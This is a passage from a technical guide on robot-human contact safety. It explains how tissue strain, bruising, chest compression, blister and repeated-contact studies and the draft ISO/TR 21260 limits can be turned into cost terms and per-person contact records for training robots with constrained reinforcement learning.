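When the 4 kg arm in the running example hits an abdomen at 0.25 m/s, the spring model gives a peak force of 48 N, almost the same as the 49 N for a hand. But the abdomen is much softer (10 N/mm in ISO/TS 15066, compared with 75 N/mm for the hand) and too heavy to recoil quickly. The arm sinks in by 4.8 mm instead of 0.7 mm, and the tissue absorbs 0.11 J, seven times as much as the hand.

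Force and pressure describe the load at the skin. Injury to muscle, ribs or organs depends largely on internal strain, the deformation of the tissue underneath. Strain is the change in length divided by the original length, so muscle at a compressive strain of 50% is compressed to half its original thickness.

### Why the largest strain can lie next to bone

Pressure that acts equally from all sides does little harm. A diver 10 m down has an extra 10 N/cm² on every part of the skin, but the muscles keep their shape because soft tissue is nearly incompressible. A robot presses from one side, so fat and muscle bulge sideways while the bone behind them stays in place. If the bone is narrow or curved, the load spreads out under the skin and then converges on a small area near the bone, where the muscle deforms most.

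*Assessment of mechanical conditions in sub-dermal tissues during sitting* (Linder-Ganz, Shabshin and colleagues, 2007) measured this effect in three men and three women. Each volunteer sat in an open MRI scanner, first on a rubber tyre that kept weight off the buttocks and then on thin, firm foam. The two images showed how far the sitting bones sank towards the seat. The team built a computer model of each person's tissue, moved the model's bones by the same distance and calculated the strain and stress (internal force per unit area) in the tissue between bone and seat. They checked the model's results at the skin with a pressure mat under the volunteers.

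The mat recorded an average peak pressure of 1.7 N/cm². The model gave a peak stress of 3.2 N/cm² and a peak compressive strain of 74% in the muscle next to the bone. Strain in the fat peaked at only 46%, partly because the model treats fat and skin as almost four times as stiff as muscle.

Linder-Ganz and colleagues also review earlier computer models by Ragan, Oomens, Gefen, Sun and their colleagues. All of these models put the highest stress in deep muscle, but their estimates of its size differ.

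| Model | Pressure at the skin (N/cm²) | Peak stress in muscle (N/cm²) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragan, 2002, sitting bones | 1.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Oomens, 2003, sitting bones | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Gefen, 2005, base of the spine | 1.5 | 400 | about 270 |
| Sun, 2005, sitting bones | 2.1 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Linder-Ganz and colleagues, sitting bones | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

The ratio of internal stress to skin pressure ranges from 1.9 to about 270, so a designer cannot multiply skin pressure by a fixed factor to get internal stress. Strain is easier to estimate because it depends more on how far the bone moves, which the scanner shows directly. In the six volunteers, the bones sank by 10 to 16 mm. Dividing each distance by the thickness of the muscle and fat beneath the bone gives an average strain of 39%, about half the calculated peak. This calculation is therefore a usable first estimate, but near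 a bony point the designer should roughly double the result.

The strain from an indentation depends on the thickness of the tissue as well as the depth of the indentation. *Methodology to Investigate Effect of Prosthetic Interface Design on Residual Limb*, a study of how artificial legs fit, points out that a smaller deformation is enough to produce possibly dangerous strain where little tissue covers the bone. An indentation of 2 mm is minor in a thigh but severe on a shin with 4 mm of tissue over the bone.

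### When strained muscle begins to die

In *Compression-induced damage and internal tissue strains are related* (2008), Ceelen, Stekelenburg and colleagues pressed an indenter into the lower legs of rats for two hours and compared MRI scans of the damage with calculated strains. The muscle showed no damage until the maximum shear strain, which measures how much the tissue changes shape, passed a threshold, after which damage rose steadily with strain. This relationship is closer than the one Sargent and colleagues found between pressure and cell death.

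Later rat experiments found similar deformation thresholds for ten minutes and two hours of loading, although the longer load caused more damage. High strain can therefore harm muscle within minutes, well before lack of blood does.

In *Strain-time cell-death threshold for skeletal muscle in a tissue-engineered model system*, Gefen, van Nierop and colleagues (2008) tested how much strain muscle cells can survive, and for how long. They pressed a half-sphere into small artificial muscles grown from mouse cells, applying strains of up to 80%, and checked for dead cells every 15 minutes. With 95% likelihood, the cells could tolerate strains below 65% for one hour and below 40% for the full 285 minutes.

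These experiments justify penalizing strain in a contact cost, with a margin for individual differences, but their percentages are not human limits. The healthy volunteers in the scanner had a peak strain of 74%, yet healthy people sit for hours without injury. They shift their weight, their blood keeps flowing, and only a small volume of muscle reaches the peak. The threshold also differs between individuals. *There is an individual tolerance to mechanical loading* describes tests on 39 rats whose muscles tolerated different amounts of compression. Damage also spread beyond the part of the muscle under the indenter.

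The volunteers' skin pressure of 1.7 N/cm² is less than a twentieth of the lowest pain-onset pressure quoted earlier, 40 N/cm² on the abdomen. Yet a person who cannot move may develop a deep wound after hours at pressures of this size. The pain limits therefore fail for long loads, because they assume that pain comes before injury. That assumption can be defended only for short loads.

### Bruises from short blows

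A bruise, or contusion, is bleeding from small vessels under unbroken skin. It is the mildest injury a blunt robot is likely to cause, so it is the best test of whether pain comes before injury. But Zanella and colleagues note that accurate data on mild injury are largely missing, because most injury research uses cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

Few of the tests on living people concern robots. Desmoulin (2007) developed a method for forensic investigators, who need to judge whether a bruise fits a witness's account. A mass falls down a pipe onto an impactor resting on the skin of a mounted limb. A force plate under the limb records the force, and a sensor on the impactor records how far it moves. The pilot study aimed to find which of these quantities best predicts a bruise. Its apparatus measures both the force and the depth needed for a contact cost.

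The clearest numbers come from *An experimental model of contusion injury in humans* (2022). The researchers dropped a mass of 4.2, 5.2, 6.2 or 7.2 kg once onto the outer thigh muscle of each of 32 men. The mass fell 67 cm and landed at about 3.6 m/s.

| Falling mass | Energy at impact | Peak force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 kg | 41 J | 1,691 ± 118 N | Less swelling, pain and loss of strength |
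| 7.2 kg | 47 J | 1,681 ± 236 N | More swelling, pain and loss of strength |

The heavier mass also caused a larger rise in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. *An experimental model of contusion injury in humans* therefore appears to show two blows with the same peak force but different injuries, which a force cost cannot distinguish. However, the peak forces may have differed, because the spring model predicts 8% more force for the heavier mass, or about 130 N, and the spread in the measurements could hide a difference of that size. Researchers have tried to separate the variables in rats by holding the energy at 5 or 7 J while changing mass and speed, but their impact speeds of 10 to 17 m/s are far above those of a robot arm.

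Both thigh impacts were also far above the pain limits. A force of 1,690 N is nearly four times the doubled ISO limit for the thigh (440 N) and more than five times the highest value Behrens and Pliske propose for that region (310 N). Even the lightest mass delivered 28 J, so the study can't show at what energy bruising begins between slight pain and 28 J.

Other work is more directly relevant to robots. Fujikawa, Sugiura and colleagues express the tolerance of soft tissue to blunt impact as a combination of contact pressure and transferred energy. Behrens and colleagues published a statistical model of impact injuries to the hand and arm in 2023. Kirschner and colleagues list four studies of skin contusion in their survey of injury data for robotics. Two of the studies tested living people, one on the hand and arm and the other on the legs. All four held the body part in place, and none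 used an edged object.

For a single short blow from a smooth surface, the evidence favours the assumption that healthy adults feel pain before they are injured. The Fraunhofer physicians also saw pain well before serious injury on arms and legs. The assumption is less secure for small bruises than for fractures, because people vary widely in how they bruise. When researchers inflicted controlled bruises on volunteers, the impact force did not predict how the bruises looked. Even a clear photograph of a bruise is therefore poor evidence of how hard a robot struck.

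### Chest compression and the viscous criterion

The chest has its own injury measures from car-safety research. The simpler one is compression: the depth δ to which something presses the chest in, divided by the chest's original depth D from front to back,

C(t) = δ(t) / D.

In cadaver tests, ribs begin to break at a compression of around 20%, and severe injury becomes likely at roughly a third. Lungs, heart and liver can also tear at a lower compression if the chest deforms quickly. In the 1980s, Ian Lau and David Viano of General Motors therefore proposed the viscous criterion, the highest value of compression multiplied by its speed:

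VC = max over t of [ C(t) · dδ/dt ].

The program must multiply compression by speed at each moment and then take the maximum. Multiplying the highest compression by the highest speed overstates the result, because the speed is zero when the compression peaks. Lau and Viano linked a VC of 1.0 m/s in a frontal impact to a 25% risk of severe chest injury. They considered the measure suitable when the chest deforms at about 3 to 30 m/s. Below 3 m/s, the injury is mainly crushing, and compression is the better measure.

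In the running example, the specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The arm produces 75 N and a depth of 3.0 mm, so for a chest 23 cm deep, the compression is 1.3%. In the spring model, the depth follows a sine curve and the speed a cosine curve, so their product peaks at half of (maximum depth × impact speed). This gives

VC = ½ × 0.013 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0016 m/s,

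about 600 times below the level for severe injury. The table adds three other cases. In the last one, the falling humanoid from the section on head strikes hits a seated person's chest at a height of 0.9 m.

| Case | Speed | Compression | VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg arm, chest free to recoil | 0.25 m/s | 1.3% | 0.0016 m/s |
| 4 kg arm, chest free to recoil | 2 m/s | 10% | 0.10 m/s |
| Strong robot presses a chest 8 cm inwards against a wall | 0.1 m/s | 35% | 0.035 m/s |
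| Humanoid falls on a seated person | 4.2 m/s | 42% | 0.9 m/s |

The slow crush could kill, but its viscous criterion (VC) is lower than that of the 2 m/s knock, so a designer who uses only VC would miss the worst chest injury that a slow robot can cause. Both measures indicate severe injury for the falling humanoid, but the exact figures mean little because the linear spring is unreliable at such depths.

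Neither level is a suitable limit for training, because both describe life-threatening injury. The measured pain limit for a chest impact, 110 N, corresponds to a depth of 4.4 mm and a compression of 1.9%.

### People for whom pain limits are unsafe

The pain studies tested healthy adults. Other people may feel pain too late or not at all, and, separately, their tissue may fail at a lower load.

People with neuropathy, nerve damage that often results from diabetes, may not feel a robot's arm against their foot. If they don't pull the foot away, a short contact can turn into a long one. People with dementia or under sedation may feel pain but be unable to report it. According to Linder-Ganz and colleagues, deep injury in immobile people may begin in less than 30 minutes and become widespread within about four hours. Clinicians can mistake deep injury for a mild sore because its full extent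 stays hidden until the skin breaks.

The second problem affects many older adults. Their skin is thinner and their ribs break at a lower compression. Blood thinners leave tissue strength unchanged but let a small bleed continue, so a blow that would otherwise leave a minor bruise may cause a large swelling that is still growing hours later.

Children's ribs bend easily, so a blow can injure the lungs without breaking a rib, and a limit derived from adult rib fractures may miss this injury. Their chests are also smaller. The 3.0 mm from the running example is 1.3% of an adult's chest depth but 2.1% of a chest 14 cm deep.

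There are too few impact data on any of these groups for separate tables. A designer can instead multiply the adult limits by a margin s, for example 1 for healthy workers and 0.5 for a home or hospital. The value 0.5 is a judgement and isn't based on injury data. The robot should not choose s by guessing someone's health from a camera image, because the image won't show that a person has neuropathy or takes blood thinners. If anyone vulnerable could plausibly be present, the lower value should apply to everyone.

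### A cost for depth and absorbed energy

No sensor on a robot measures strain inside a person, so the cost has to estimate it from quantities that a simulator can provide. Penetration depth δ is the first. The second is absorbed energy, which the program adds up while the depth is increasing:

E = Σ Fₜ · δ̇ₜ · Δt,

where Fₜ is the contact force and δ̇ₜ the rate at which the depth grows. Let δ̂ be the greatest depth in a contact and Ê the energy absorbed up to that moment. The cost compares them with limits for the body region:

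r = (1/s) · max( δ̂ / δ_lim , √(Ê / E_lim) ) and c_deep = max(0, r − 1).

The energy in a spring grows with the square of how far it is compressed, so taking the square root puts the two ratios on the same scale. Using the larger ratio avoids penalizing the robot twice for the same deformation.

Until someone measures depth limits directly, the designer can derive them from pain limits with δ_lim = F_lim / k and E_lim = F_lim² / 2k. The table uses the specification's stiffness values and the lower end of the transient limits proposed by Behrens and Pliske. The last three columns give values for the 4 kg arm at 0.25 m/s.

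| Region | F_lim | δ_lim | E_lim | Depth | Energy | c_deep, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 250 N | 3.3 mm | 0.42 J | 0.7 mm | 0.02 J | 0 |
| Thigh | 220 N | 4.4 mm | 0.48 J | 2.2 mm | 0.12 J | 0 |
| Chest | 110 N | 4.4 mm | 0.24 J | 3.0 mm | 0.11 J | 0.37 |
| Abdomen | 80 N | 8.0 mm | 0.32 J | 4.8 mm | 0.11 J | 0.19 |

With s = 1, all four costs are zero. With s = 0.5, the arm has to slow to 0.18 m/s near the chest and 0.21 m/s near the abdomen, but it can keep its speed near the hands and thighs.

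For a linear spring of known stiffness, the depth and energy ratios both equal the force ratio F̂ / F_lim. The new cost then adds only the margin, and a designer could get the same result by lowering the force limits. The new cost adds information when a person's stiffness differs from the value in the table. Suppose someone's abdomen is half as stiff as the specification assumes. At the same speed, the peak force falls from 48 to 34 N while the depth rises from 4.8 to 6.7 mm. A force cost would rate this contact as milder, but c_deep rises from 0.19 to 0.69. The absorbed energy stays at 0.11 J because it depends only on the masses and the speed.

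This is a good reason to include energy even when the depth is uncertain. Zanella and colleagues also cite skull tests in which the energy needed to cause a fracture varied less than the peak force. But energy doesn't account for contact area. As they point out, a needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results, so the term for edges and held tools has to stay active.

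The energy already depends on the rate δ̇. A separate term for the viscous criterion (VC) would never change the result here, because a chest impact exceeds the 4.4 mm depth limit long before VC approaches 1.0 m/s. VC is still worth recording in tests of humanoids and other robots that can strike or fall at more than 3 m/s.

For a sustained hold, the limits should come from the lower quasi-static forces, and the hold term from the section on clamping accounts for how long the hold lasts. A care robot that lifts or supports someone also needs an estimate of strain over bony points such as the hips and heels. Estimating peak strain as twice the indentation depth divided by the tissue thickness is enough to compare two ways of holding a person. If a support sinks 10 mm into tissue 30 mm thick, the estimated peak strain is 67%, and a wider support that sinks only 5 mm halves it.

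### Choosing between a spring and a tissue model

The spring model needs only a mass and a stiffness for each body region, and a training program can evaluate it millions of times. A finite element model, like the one Linder-Ganz and colleagues used, divides the tissue into thousands of small blocks and calculates how each one deforms.

| | Spring for each region | Finite element model |
|---|---|---|
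| Needs | Stiffness, effective masses, impact speed | Body shape from scans, properties of each tissue, contact shape |
| Provides | Depth, peak force, absorbed energy | Strain and stress at every point |
| Fails when | Bone lies close to the skin, or the contact is deep, long or narrow | The person or the tissue properties differ from the model |
| Cost in training | Negligible | Usually too slow for every time step |

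The spring also has the same stiffness at every depth, whereas real tissue stiffens as it compresses. The overlap between two shapes in an ordinary rigid-body simulator is not a valid δ, because it depends on the solver's settings rather than on the properties of flesh. The program can instead calculate δ from the force and the regional stiffness, or put a soft layer with that stiffness on the simulated body.

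The detailed model can seem more accurate than it is. The sitting model covers a slice of tissue only 4 mm thick and uses muscle stiffness values from pigs. It also describes tissue that has been under load for more than about 20 seconds and has relaxed to half its initial stiffness, so it cannot predict an impact without new material data. *Finite element modeling of inter-individual variation in soft tissue mechanical response* (2026) identifies tissue thickness, stiffness and composition as key influences on how load travels inwards. All three vary between people, so a model that is precise for one healthy volunteer may be wrong for the next patient.

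Before training, the designer can run the tissue model for a range of body shapes, contact points, tool shapes and forces, and store the highest strain for each combination. During training, the program looks up the stored values, as it does the permitted speed for a sharp tool, and uses the highest strain among the body shapes that could be present. This effort is hard to justify for an industrial arm that only brushes against hands and forearms, where the spring model with a margin is enough. The spring model is not enough for a robot that lifts patients, because it leaves out the strain beside the bone, where the most serious injury would start.

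## Cost terms for repeated and light contact

An arm that brushes a worker's hand every two to three minutes makes about 200 contacts in an eight-hour shift. In the running example, the 4 kg arm produces 40 N on a free hand at 0.20 m/s. Every cost term described so far is zero for all 200 of these touches, and also for a single 120 N blow to the same hand. To decide whether the repeated touches or the single blow is worse, a designer has to know how load adds up over a day, which differs between skin, nerves, tendons and the brain.

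### Blisters from rubbing and tugging

Friction has the best evidence, some of it from robots. *Friction Blisters of the Feet* (2024), a review of mostly sporting and military research, describes a blister as a tear within the skin's outer layer. The surface of the skin sticks to the shoe while the bone underneath moves back and forth, and the layers between them shear until they fatigue. A robot cuff that grips the skin and tugs can therefore raise a blister without sliding. A cost based on sliding distance would miss this, so the cost should use shear stress, the sideways force divided by the contact area.

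People differ greatly in how much rubbing they tolerate. The review reports that Naylor rubbed the shins of 19 medical students and doctors, who blistered after 27 to 138 cycles. When Sulzberger and colleagues rubbed the palms of 54 military personnel with a constant force, some blistered in 3 minutes and others had no blister after 50 minutes. Moist skin blisters sooner. Skin also adapts to rubbing over days, so a new user of a wearable robot is at more risk than someone who has worn it for a month.

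Mao, Yamada and colleagues (2017) studied skin damage from robots that help people move. In *Safety verification method for preventing friction blisters*, they rubbed pig skin at different shear stresses and mapped the safe combinations of stress and time. They found the map consistent with human skin and used it to check a robot that helps people stand up and sit down. Sakai (2018) applied the resulting curve to the cuff of a wearable robot. A robot arm dragged a padded cuff over an artificial hip bone with a force of 20 N, and the team scaled the results up to 50 N, a severe load for such a cuff. The endurance time below is how long rubbing can continue before the risk of a wound becomes unacceptable.

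| Height of the bony bump | Peak shear stress | Endurance time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm lower than in the scanned person | 2.95 N/cm² | 1,320 s |
| As in the scanned person | 3.39 N/cm² | 676 s |
| 1 mm higher | 3.68 N/cm² | 453 s |

A 2 mm difference in hip shape cuts the safe time by almost two-thirds. In these figures, endurance time falls with roughly the 4.8th power of shear stress. In Naylor's experiments, doubling the friction load damaged skin three times as fast, which suggests a much weaker dependence, with a power of about 1.6. The two results come from different skin and apparatus, and we can't tell from them which is more accurate for a robot's touch.

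### Pain from repeated presses

Repeated pressing can hurt more than a single press of the same force. O'Neill, Nim and Chang tested this on volunteers with a hand-held probe designed for back-pain clinics (*Validation of a spring loaded probe for single and repeat pressure pain*, 2024). Ten one-second presses of 5 kg hurt more than one three-second press at the same load. That load is about 49 N, the same as the peak force in the running example, although the probe's rounded tip was only 15 mm across. After ten presses of 8 kg, a flat tip with rounded edges left red rings that were still visible two minutes later, while a ball-shaped tip left none.

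The extra pain from repeated presses arises in the spinal cord. According to *Controlled manual loading of body tissues*, nerve cells there have not fully recovered from one painful signal when the next arrives, so their response grows. The presses usually have to be strong enough to activate pain nerves and only a few seconds apart. *Greater mechanical temporal summation of pain in Latinx-Americans* gives a minimum rate of one press every three seconds. Repetition can also dull the response.

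Sensitisation therefore gives little reason to restrict touches of 40 N that come minutes apart. But a pain limit measured with one press is too high for the tenth press in a row. The simplest correction is to treat contacts on the same body region less than three seconds apart as one long contact. This also stops a policy from resetting a clamping deadline by briefly letting go.

### Tendons and repetitive work

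Tendons wear out under repeated load, but the evidence comes from laboratories and factories, and none of it involves contact with robots. Schechtman and Bader (1997) repeatedly stretched tendons from human feet at loads between 10 and 90% of their breaking strength. Their fitted line predicts failure after roughly 3,000 pulls at half the breaking strength and 300,000 at a fifth. The tendons were dead and could not repair themselves, so living tendon should last longer.

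In a study of 574 workers at six industrial sites, Silverstein, Fine and Armstrong (1986) found that the odds of hand and wrist disorders were about thirty times as high in jobs that combined high force with high repetition as in jobs that had neither. They counted an average hand force above about 4 kg (close to 40 N) as high. This threshold does not apply to a 40 N touch from a robot, because it describes the worker's own effort, which loads the tendons along their length, while a robot knocking the back of a hand barely stretches them.

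Ordinary bumps give no basis for a separate tendon term. Working with a robot that repeatedly pulls on someone's hand, or hands over heavy tools all day, is closer to the factory jobs. For that work, the program should record the force the person has to exert as well as the force on the skin.

### Repeated minor blows to the head

The data on repeated head impacts come from sport. Lipton and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 37 amateur footballers who had headed a ball between 32 and 5,400 times in the previous year. Changes in the brain's white matter appeared above about 885 to 1,550 headers a year, depending on the brain region, and memory scores were lower above about 1,800. The players estimated their own totals, and a single round of scans cannot show that heading caused the differences.

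Di Virgilio and colleagues (2016) tested the short-term effect of heading by having 19 players each head 20 balls from a machine in ten minutes, with head accelerations of about 13 times gravity. Errors on two memory tests rose by 41% and 67% immediately afterwards and returned to normal within 24 hours. The experiment had no control group, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the change.

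In the running example, a free head accelerates at about 3.3 times gravity, a quarter of the acceleration in the heading experiment. Nobody knows how many such blows a person can take, and nobody has tested this with robots. The zero-budget constraint already forbids all head contact, but a record is still useful for contacts that happen anyway. It should count every head contact and never reduce the count with time, because the sports data suggest effects on timescales from a day to a year.

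### The draft ISO limits for repeated contact

ISO/DTR 21260, the draft technical report on machines in general mentioned in the section on head strikes, links the permitted force to how often contact happens. ISO sorts contacts into five groups. Impulsive contacts correspond roughly to the transient contacts of ISO/TS 15066. Supplied energy is the kinetic energy that the moving part brings to the contact.

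| Group | Type of contact | Frequency for one person | Maximum force | Maximum pressure or shear stress | Maximum supplied energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impulsive, below pain | Unrestricted | 44 N | 56 N/cm² | 0.18 J/cm² |
| 2 | Impulsive, above pain | Once a day | 120 N | 150 N/cm² | 1.0 J/cm² |
| 3 | Quasi-static, below pain | Unrestricted | 22 N | 28 N/cm² | – |
| 4 | Quasi-static, stronger than group 3 | Once a day | 43 N | 54 N/cm² | – |
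| 5 | Sliding | Up to once a second | – | 5 N/cm² for a single slide, 2.5 N/cm² beyond 30 minutes | – |

A curve gives the limit for sliding that repeats for less than 30 minutes. Group 5 also covers lifting or moving a person, where the force may be whatever the task requires and can build up gradually.

These limits are far stricter than those in ISO/TS 15066, which allows 280 N for a short blow to the hand. The draft's 44 N is just below 46 N, the lowest pain threshold the Fraunhofer team recorded for a blunt impact on the back of the hand, so group 1 should be painless for nearly everyone. In group 2, ISO accepts a higher risk of slight injuries such as minor bruises. The force limits are the same for every part of the body up to the shoulders, and each matches the pressure limit times the draft's minimum contact area of 0.8 cm². A cost term based on these force limits is easy to write,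 but it ignores that a hand can tolerate more force than an abdomen.

In the running example, the 49 N contact exceeds the force limit for group 1, so it may happen to the same person only once a day. At 0.22 m/s, the force would be 44 N, with no restriction on frequency. The limit of 120 N corresponds to 0.61 m/s. If the hand is resting on a table, the arm's 137 N impact exceeds even the limit for group 2, and the 100 N hold that followed it in the section on clamping is more than twice the limit for group 4.

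In the opening comparison, the draft does not restrict the 200 touches at 40 N if they are brief and meet the pressure and energy limits. It permits the single 120 N blow, but not a second one that day. If the arm traps the hand and keeps pressing at 40 N, the contact moves to group 4 and may happen only once.

The ISO draft focuses on adults and excludes contact above the shoulders, sharp surfaces, electrical hazards and extreme temperatures. It also leaves out what happens after contact, such as a fall, so a home robot could stay within every limit in the table and still knock over an elderly person with a gentle push.

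In 2018, ISO circulated a version of the document intended as a full standard. It named its three impact groups by how often contact occurs (high-frequency, occasional and rare) and banned contact within 50 mm of the eye. According to ISO's project listing, the European standards committee later abandoned its adoption of that version. ISO began work on a technical report in April 2020. Voting on the final draft closed on 18 September 2025, and Certifico's *ISO/TR 21260* (2025) listed the report as in its final production steps. But on 6 October ISO referred it back to the committee, where it remained in May 2026. A designer can use its structure and numbers as a proposal, but cannot claim that a robot complies with it.

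The sliding limits agree fairly well with the blister curve, which gives about 2.8 N/cm² at 30 minutes, compared with 2.5 in the draft. However, ISO took its sliding limits from a single study, which may have used the same experiments as the curve. If the curve continued at the same slope, 2.5 N/cm² would become unsafe after about 50 minutes, so it is a doubtful limit for a cuff that someone wears all day. Testing a real robot against this limit also requires a separate method, because ISO's published test procedure for robot contacts excludes friction and shearing.

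### From fatigue rules to a contact dose

A dose replaces fixed groups with a running total. The idea comes from metal fatigue, where engineers use a rule named after Palmgren and Miner. Suppose a part survives N(F) cycles at load F. Each cycle then uses up 1/N(F) of its life, and the part fails when the fractions add up to 1. For many materials, N falls as a power of the load:

N(F) = N_ref · (F_ref / F)^p.

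Here N_ref is the number of cycles that the part survives at a reference load F_ref. Adding up 1/N(F) over all contacts and multiplying by N_ref gives the dose

D = Σ (Fᵢ / F_ref)^p,

which reaches N_ref at failure. The exponent p sets how much harder contacts count for. With p = 1, doubling the force doubles the dose, while with p = 4 it multiplies the dose by 16. The rule ignores the order of the loads and any healing between them.

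Rules on workplace vibration use the same kind of sum. European law expresses exposure to vibrating hand tools as A(8) = a · √(T/8), where a is the acceleration and T the hours of use. The exponent is 2, so doubling the acceleration cuts the permitted time to a quarter. Employers must act when exposure reaches 2.5 m/s² and may not let it exceed 5 m/s². For whole-body vibration that includes jolts, the vibration dose value sums fourth powers of acceleration. A related method for repeated shocks to the spine uses sixth powers.

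With a reference force of 120 N, the single blow has a dose of 1 and the 200 touches have a dose of 200 / 3^p.

| Exponent p | Where it comes from | Dose of 200 touches at 40 N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain addition of forces | 67 |
| 1.6 | Naylor's friction tests on shins | 35 |
| 2 | Hand-tool vibration | 22 |
| 4 | Whole-body vibration with jolts | 2.5 |
| 4.8 | Blister curve for wearable robots | 1.0 |
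| 6 | Repeated shocks to the spine | 0.27 |
| 8 | Smooth metal parts, at the low end of their range | 0.03 |

Depending on the exponent, the light touches are anywhere from 67 times worse than the blow to about 30 times milder. The only exponent measured with robots in mind makes the two almost equal, but it describes rubbing, which neither contact involves. No experiment on robots has established which row a designer should use for a plain press or knock. A policy trained with p = 1 will allow an occasional hard blow to avoid many light ones, and one trained with p = 8 will do the reverse. A designer who picks an exponent for convenience may not notice that it changes the robot's behavior in this way.

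The cost is much less sensitive to the exponent p if the program counts contacts above 44 N separately, as in the draft report, and uses a dose only for lighter ones, with 44 N as the reference. The 200 touches at 40 N then have a dose of 182 for p = 1, 137 for p = 4 and 93 for p = 8. These differ by a factor of two, compared with more than two thousand before. The exponent still matters a lot for touches of 5 or 10 N, but those are the least likely to injure anyone.

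### A running record for each person

Most training programs reset the contact dose at the start of each episode. If an episode lasts half a minute and contains one touch, 200 touches are spread over 200 episodes, and each episode stays within its dose limit. The program therefore has to store the dose outside the episode, separately for each person touched. It keeps three numbers per person.

The first is n, the number of contacts above the unrestricted limit (44 N for a brief contact, 22 N for a sustained one) in the past 24 hours. A rolling window is safer than a calendar day, which would allow a night worker one blow just before midnight and another just after. Each time such a contact occurs, the program adds

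c_day = max(0, n − 1),

so the first is free, the second costs 1 and the third costs 2. Anything above 120 N, or above 43 N if sustained, should count as a violation even the first time.

The second number is the dose D from lighter contacts, which the program stores for each body region and updates after every touch:

D ← D · 2^(−Δt/T) + (F̂ / 44 N)^p and c_light = max(0, D / D_lim − 1).

Here F̂ is the peak force of the new touch, Δt is the time since the last one, and T is the recovery half-life, the time in which half of the old dose disappears. If the 200 touches are spread evenly over eight hours, a half-life of four hours leaves a dose equivalent to about 108 touches at the end of the shift, while a half-life of one hour leaves about 36. Nobody has measured this recovery for robot contact, so a designer should start with a long half-life. The limit D_lim isn't based on injury data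 either, but it can reflect comfort, since few people would want to work beside a machine that bumped them 200 times a day, even if it never left a mark.

The third number is for rubbing, where the blister curve replaces an arbitrary limit:

S = Σ Δt / t_end(τₜ), with t_end(τ) = 676 s × (3.39 / τ)^4.8.

In this formula, Δt is the length of a time step and τ is the shear stress in N/cm². S reaches 1 when the endurance time is used up. It can also decay, but with a long half-life, because damaged skin takes days to heal. Since people vary widely, the program could start adding a cost when S reaches 0.5. For the cuff that pressed on the hip with 50 N, that takes less than six minutes. At 20 N, the curve would give more than seven hours, though that stress is well outside the range in Sakai's table.

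The record also has to cover every robot in the workplace. If three robots keep separate counts, each can hit the same worker once a day within its own limit, so the worker can be hit three times a day. A shared count can still fail if two robots check it at the same moment, find the allowance unused, and both speed up. To prevent this, a robot can reserve the allowance before it moves fast enough for a contact to exceed 44 N, then release it if no contact follows. After someone receives a hard contact, every robot near that person has to keep to the lower speed (0.22 m/s for the 4 kg arm and a free hand) for the next 24 hours.

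### Why discounting hides late contacts

Many learning algorithms multiply each future cost by a discount factor γ for every time step between it and the present, so the cost of a contact t steps away has a weight of γ^t. With the common value of 0.99, the weight after 500 steps is 0.0066. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, that is 50 seconds away.

Suppose the robot touches a person 200 times, once a minute, beginning with the first step. The second touch has a weight of 0.0024 and the third is negligible, so all 200 count as 1.002 touches. A budget of two touches would appear to be about half used. Raising γ helps only a little over a working day. For a contact to keep half its weight after eight hours, γ would have to be about 0.9999976, and with values so close to 1, the algorithm learns from very noisy estimates.

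Recovery and discounting can look alike in code because both multiply a number by a factor slightly below 1. Recovery reduces the weight of past contacts because the body heals, while the discount factor γ reduces the weight of future contacts because of how the algorithm plans, and doesn't represent healing. A designer who already discounts the cost still needs the recovery term, and should not choose γ to imitate healing.

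Training that does not always begin with an unharmed person avoids part of the problem. The program can start each episode with the record left by the last one, or with a random record, from empty to almost full. A touch that would have come late in the shift then comes early in an episode, where discounting hardly reduces its weight. For the policy to learn from this, its observations must include the record. The section on combining the terms covers general methods for history-dependent costs.

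### Identifying people or assuming the worst

To keep a record for each person, the robots have to identify everyone they touch. Face recognition would do this, but European data-protection law gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people. The record is also sensitive because an employer could use it to find out who works closest to the machines, who gets in their way or who complains of pain after few contacts. Workers who suspect this may cover their badges or stay out of the camera's view, and the record then misses their contacts.

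To reduce the intrusion, a badge can transmit a random code that changes every few days. The program can also immediately delete everything except the current totals and the times of recent hard contacts, which are all it needs. But the count of head contacts should not expire. The worker or an occupational physician could keep that part of the record.

The alternative is to identify nobody and treat every contact as if it were with the same person. As long as the robots detect every contact, this shared count never understates anyone's dose, but it becomes more restrictive as the group grows. With ten workers, the individual rule would allow up to ten hard contacts a day, one for each worker, while the shared count would slow all the robots after the first one. Twenty light touches for each worker would add up to 200 on the shared record.

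Anonymous tracking lies between the two. Cameras can follow each person as an unnamed moving shape, and the system can attach the contact record to that shape. When the system loses someone behind a shelf, it should give the next unknown shape the highest record among the people it might be. If two people cross and it cannot tell them apart, it should give both the higher of their two records. Under these rules, tracking errors slow the robot but never hide a contact. In a busy workplace, however, most people would soon have the highest record, and the method would become a shared count.

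A shared count is better in a home with two residents because it restricts the robot little and doesn't require identifying anyone. It also works well in a factory where robots rarely touch anyone, since the count is nearly always zero. Individual records justify the loss of privacy mainly where contact is part of the robot's job. A wearable robot or a lifting aid in a care home touches the same people many times a day, and a shared limit would stop it from working.

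## Combining the terms in constrained reinforcement learning

A robot that hands tools to people in a workshop could pin a hand, scratch it with a screwdriver and pass close to a face, all within a few minutes, so its policy has to keep several costs low at once. The table lists the terms from the previous five sections. The budget sizes are design choices.

| Mechanism | What a peak leaves out | Extra state for the learner | Cost | Budget and period |
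|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Duration of the force, and whether the body part can recoil | Trapping flag b and current force, plus a timer if there is a deadline | c_impact, c_hold | 1 for the worst 1% of episodes |
| Edges and held tools | Shape, direction and speed of the leading feature | Object in the gripper, its shape class and how the gripper holds it | c_sharp, c_point | 0.1 for the worst 1% of episodes, and zero at every step for unguarded blades |
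| Head and face | The region that the robot is about to hit | Position and speed of the nearest head, and whether something supports it | c_head | Zero at every step |
| Injury below the skin | Depth and absorbed energy | Body region, and the depth and energy so far in this contact | c_deep | 0.1 for the worst 1% of episodes |
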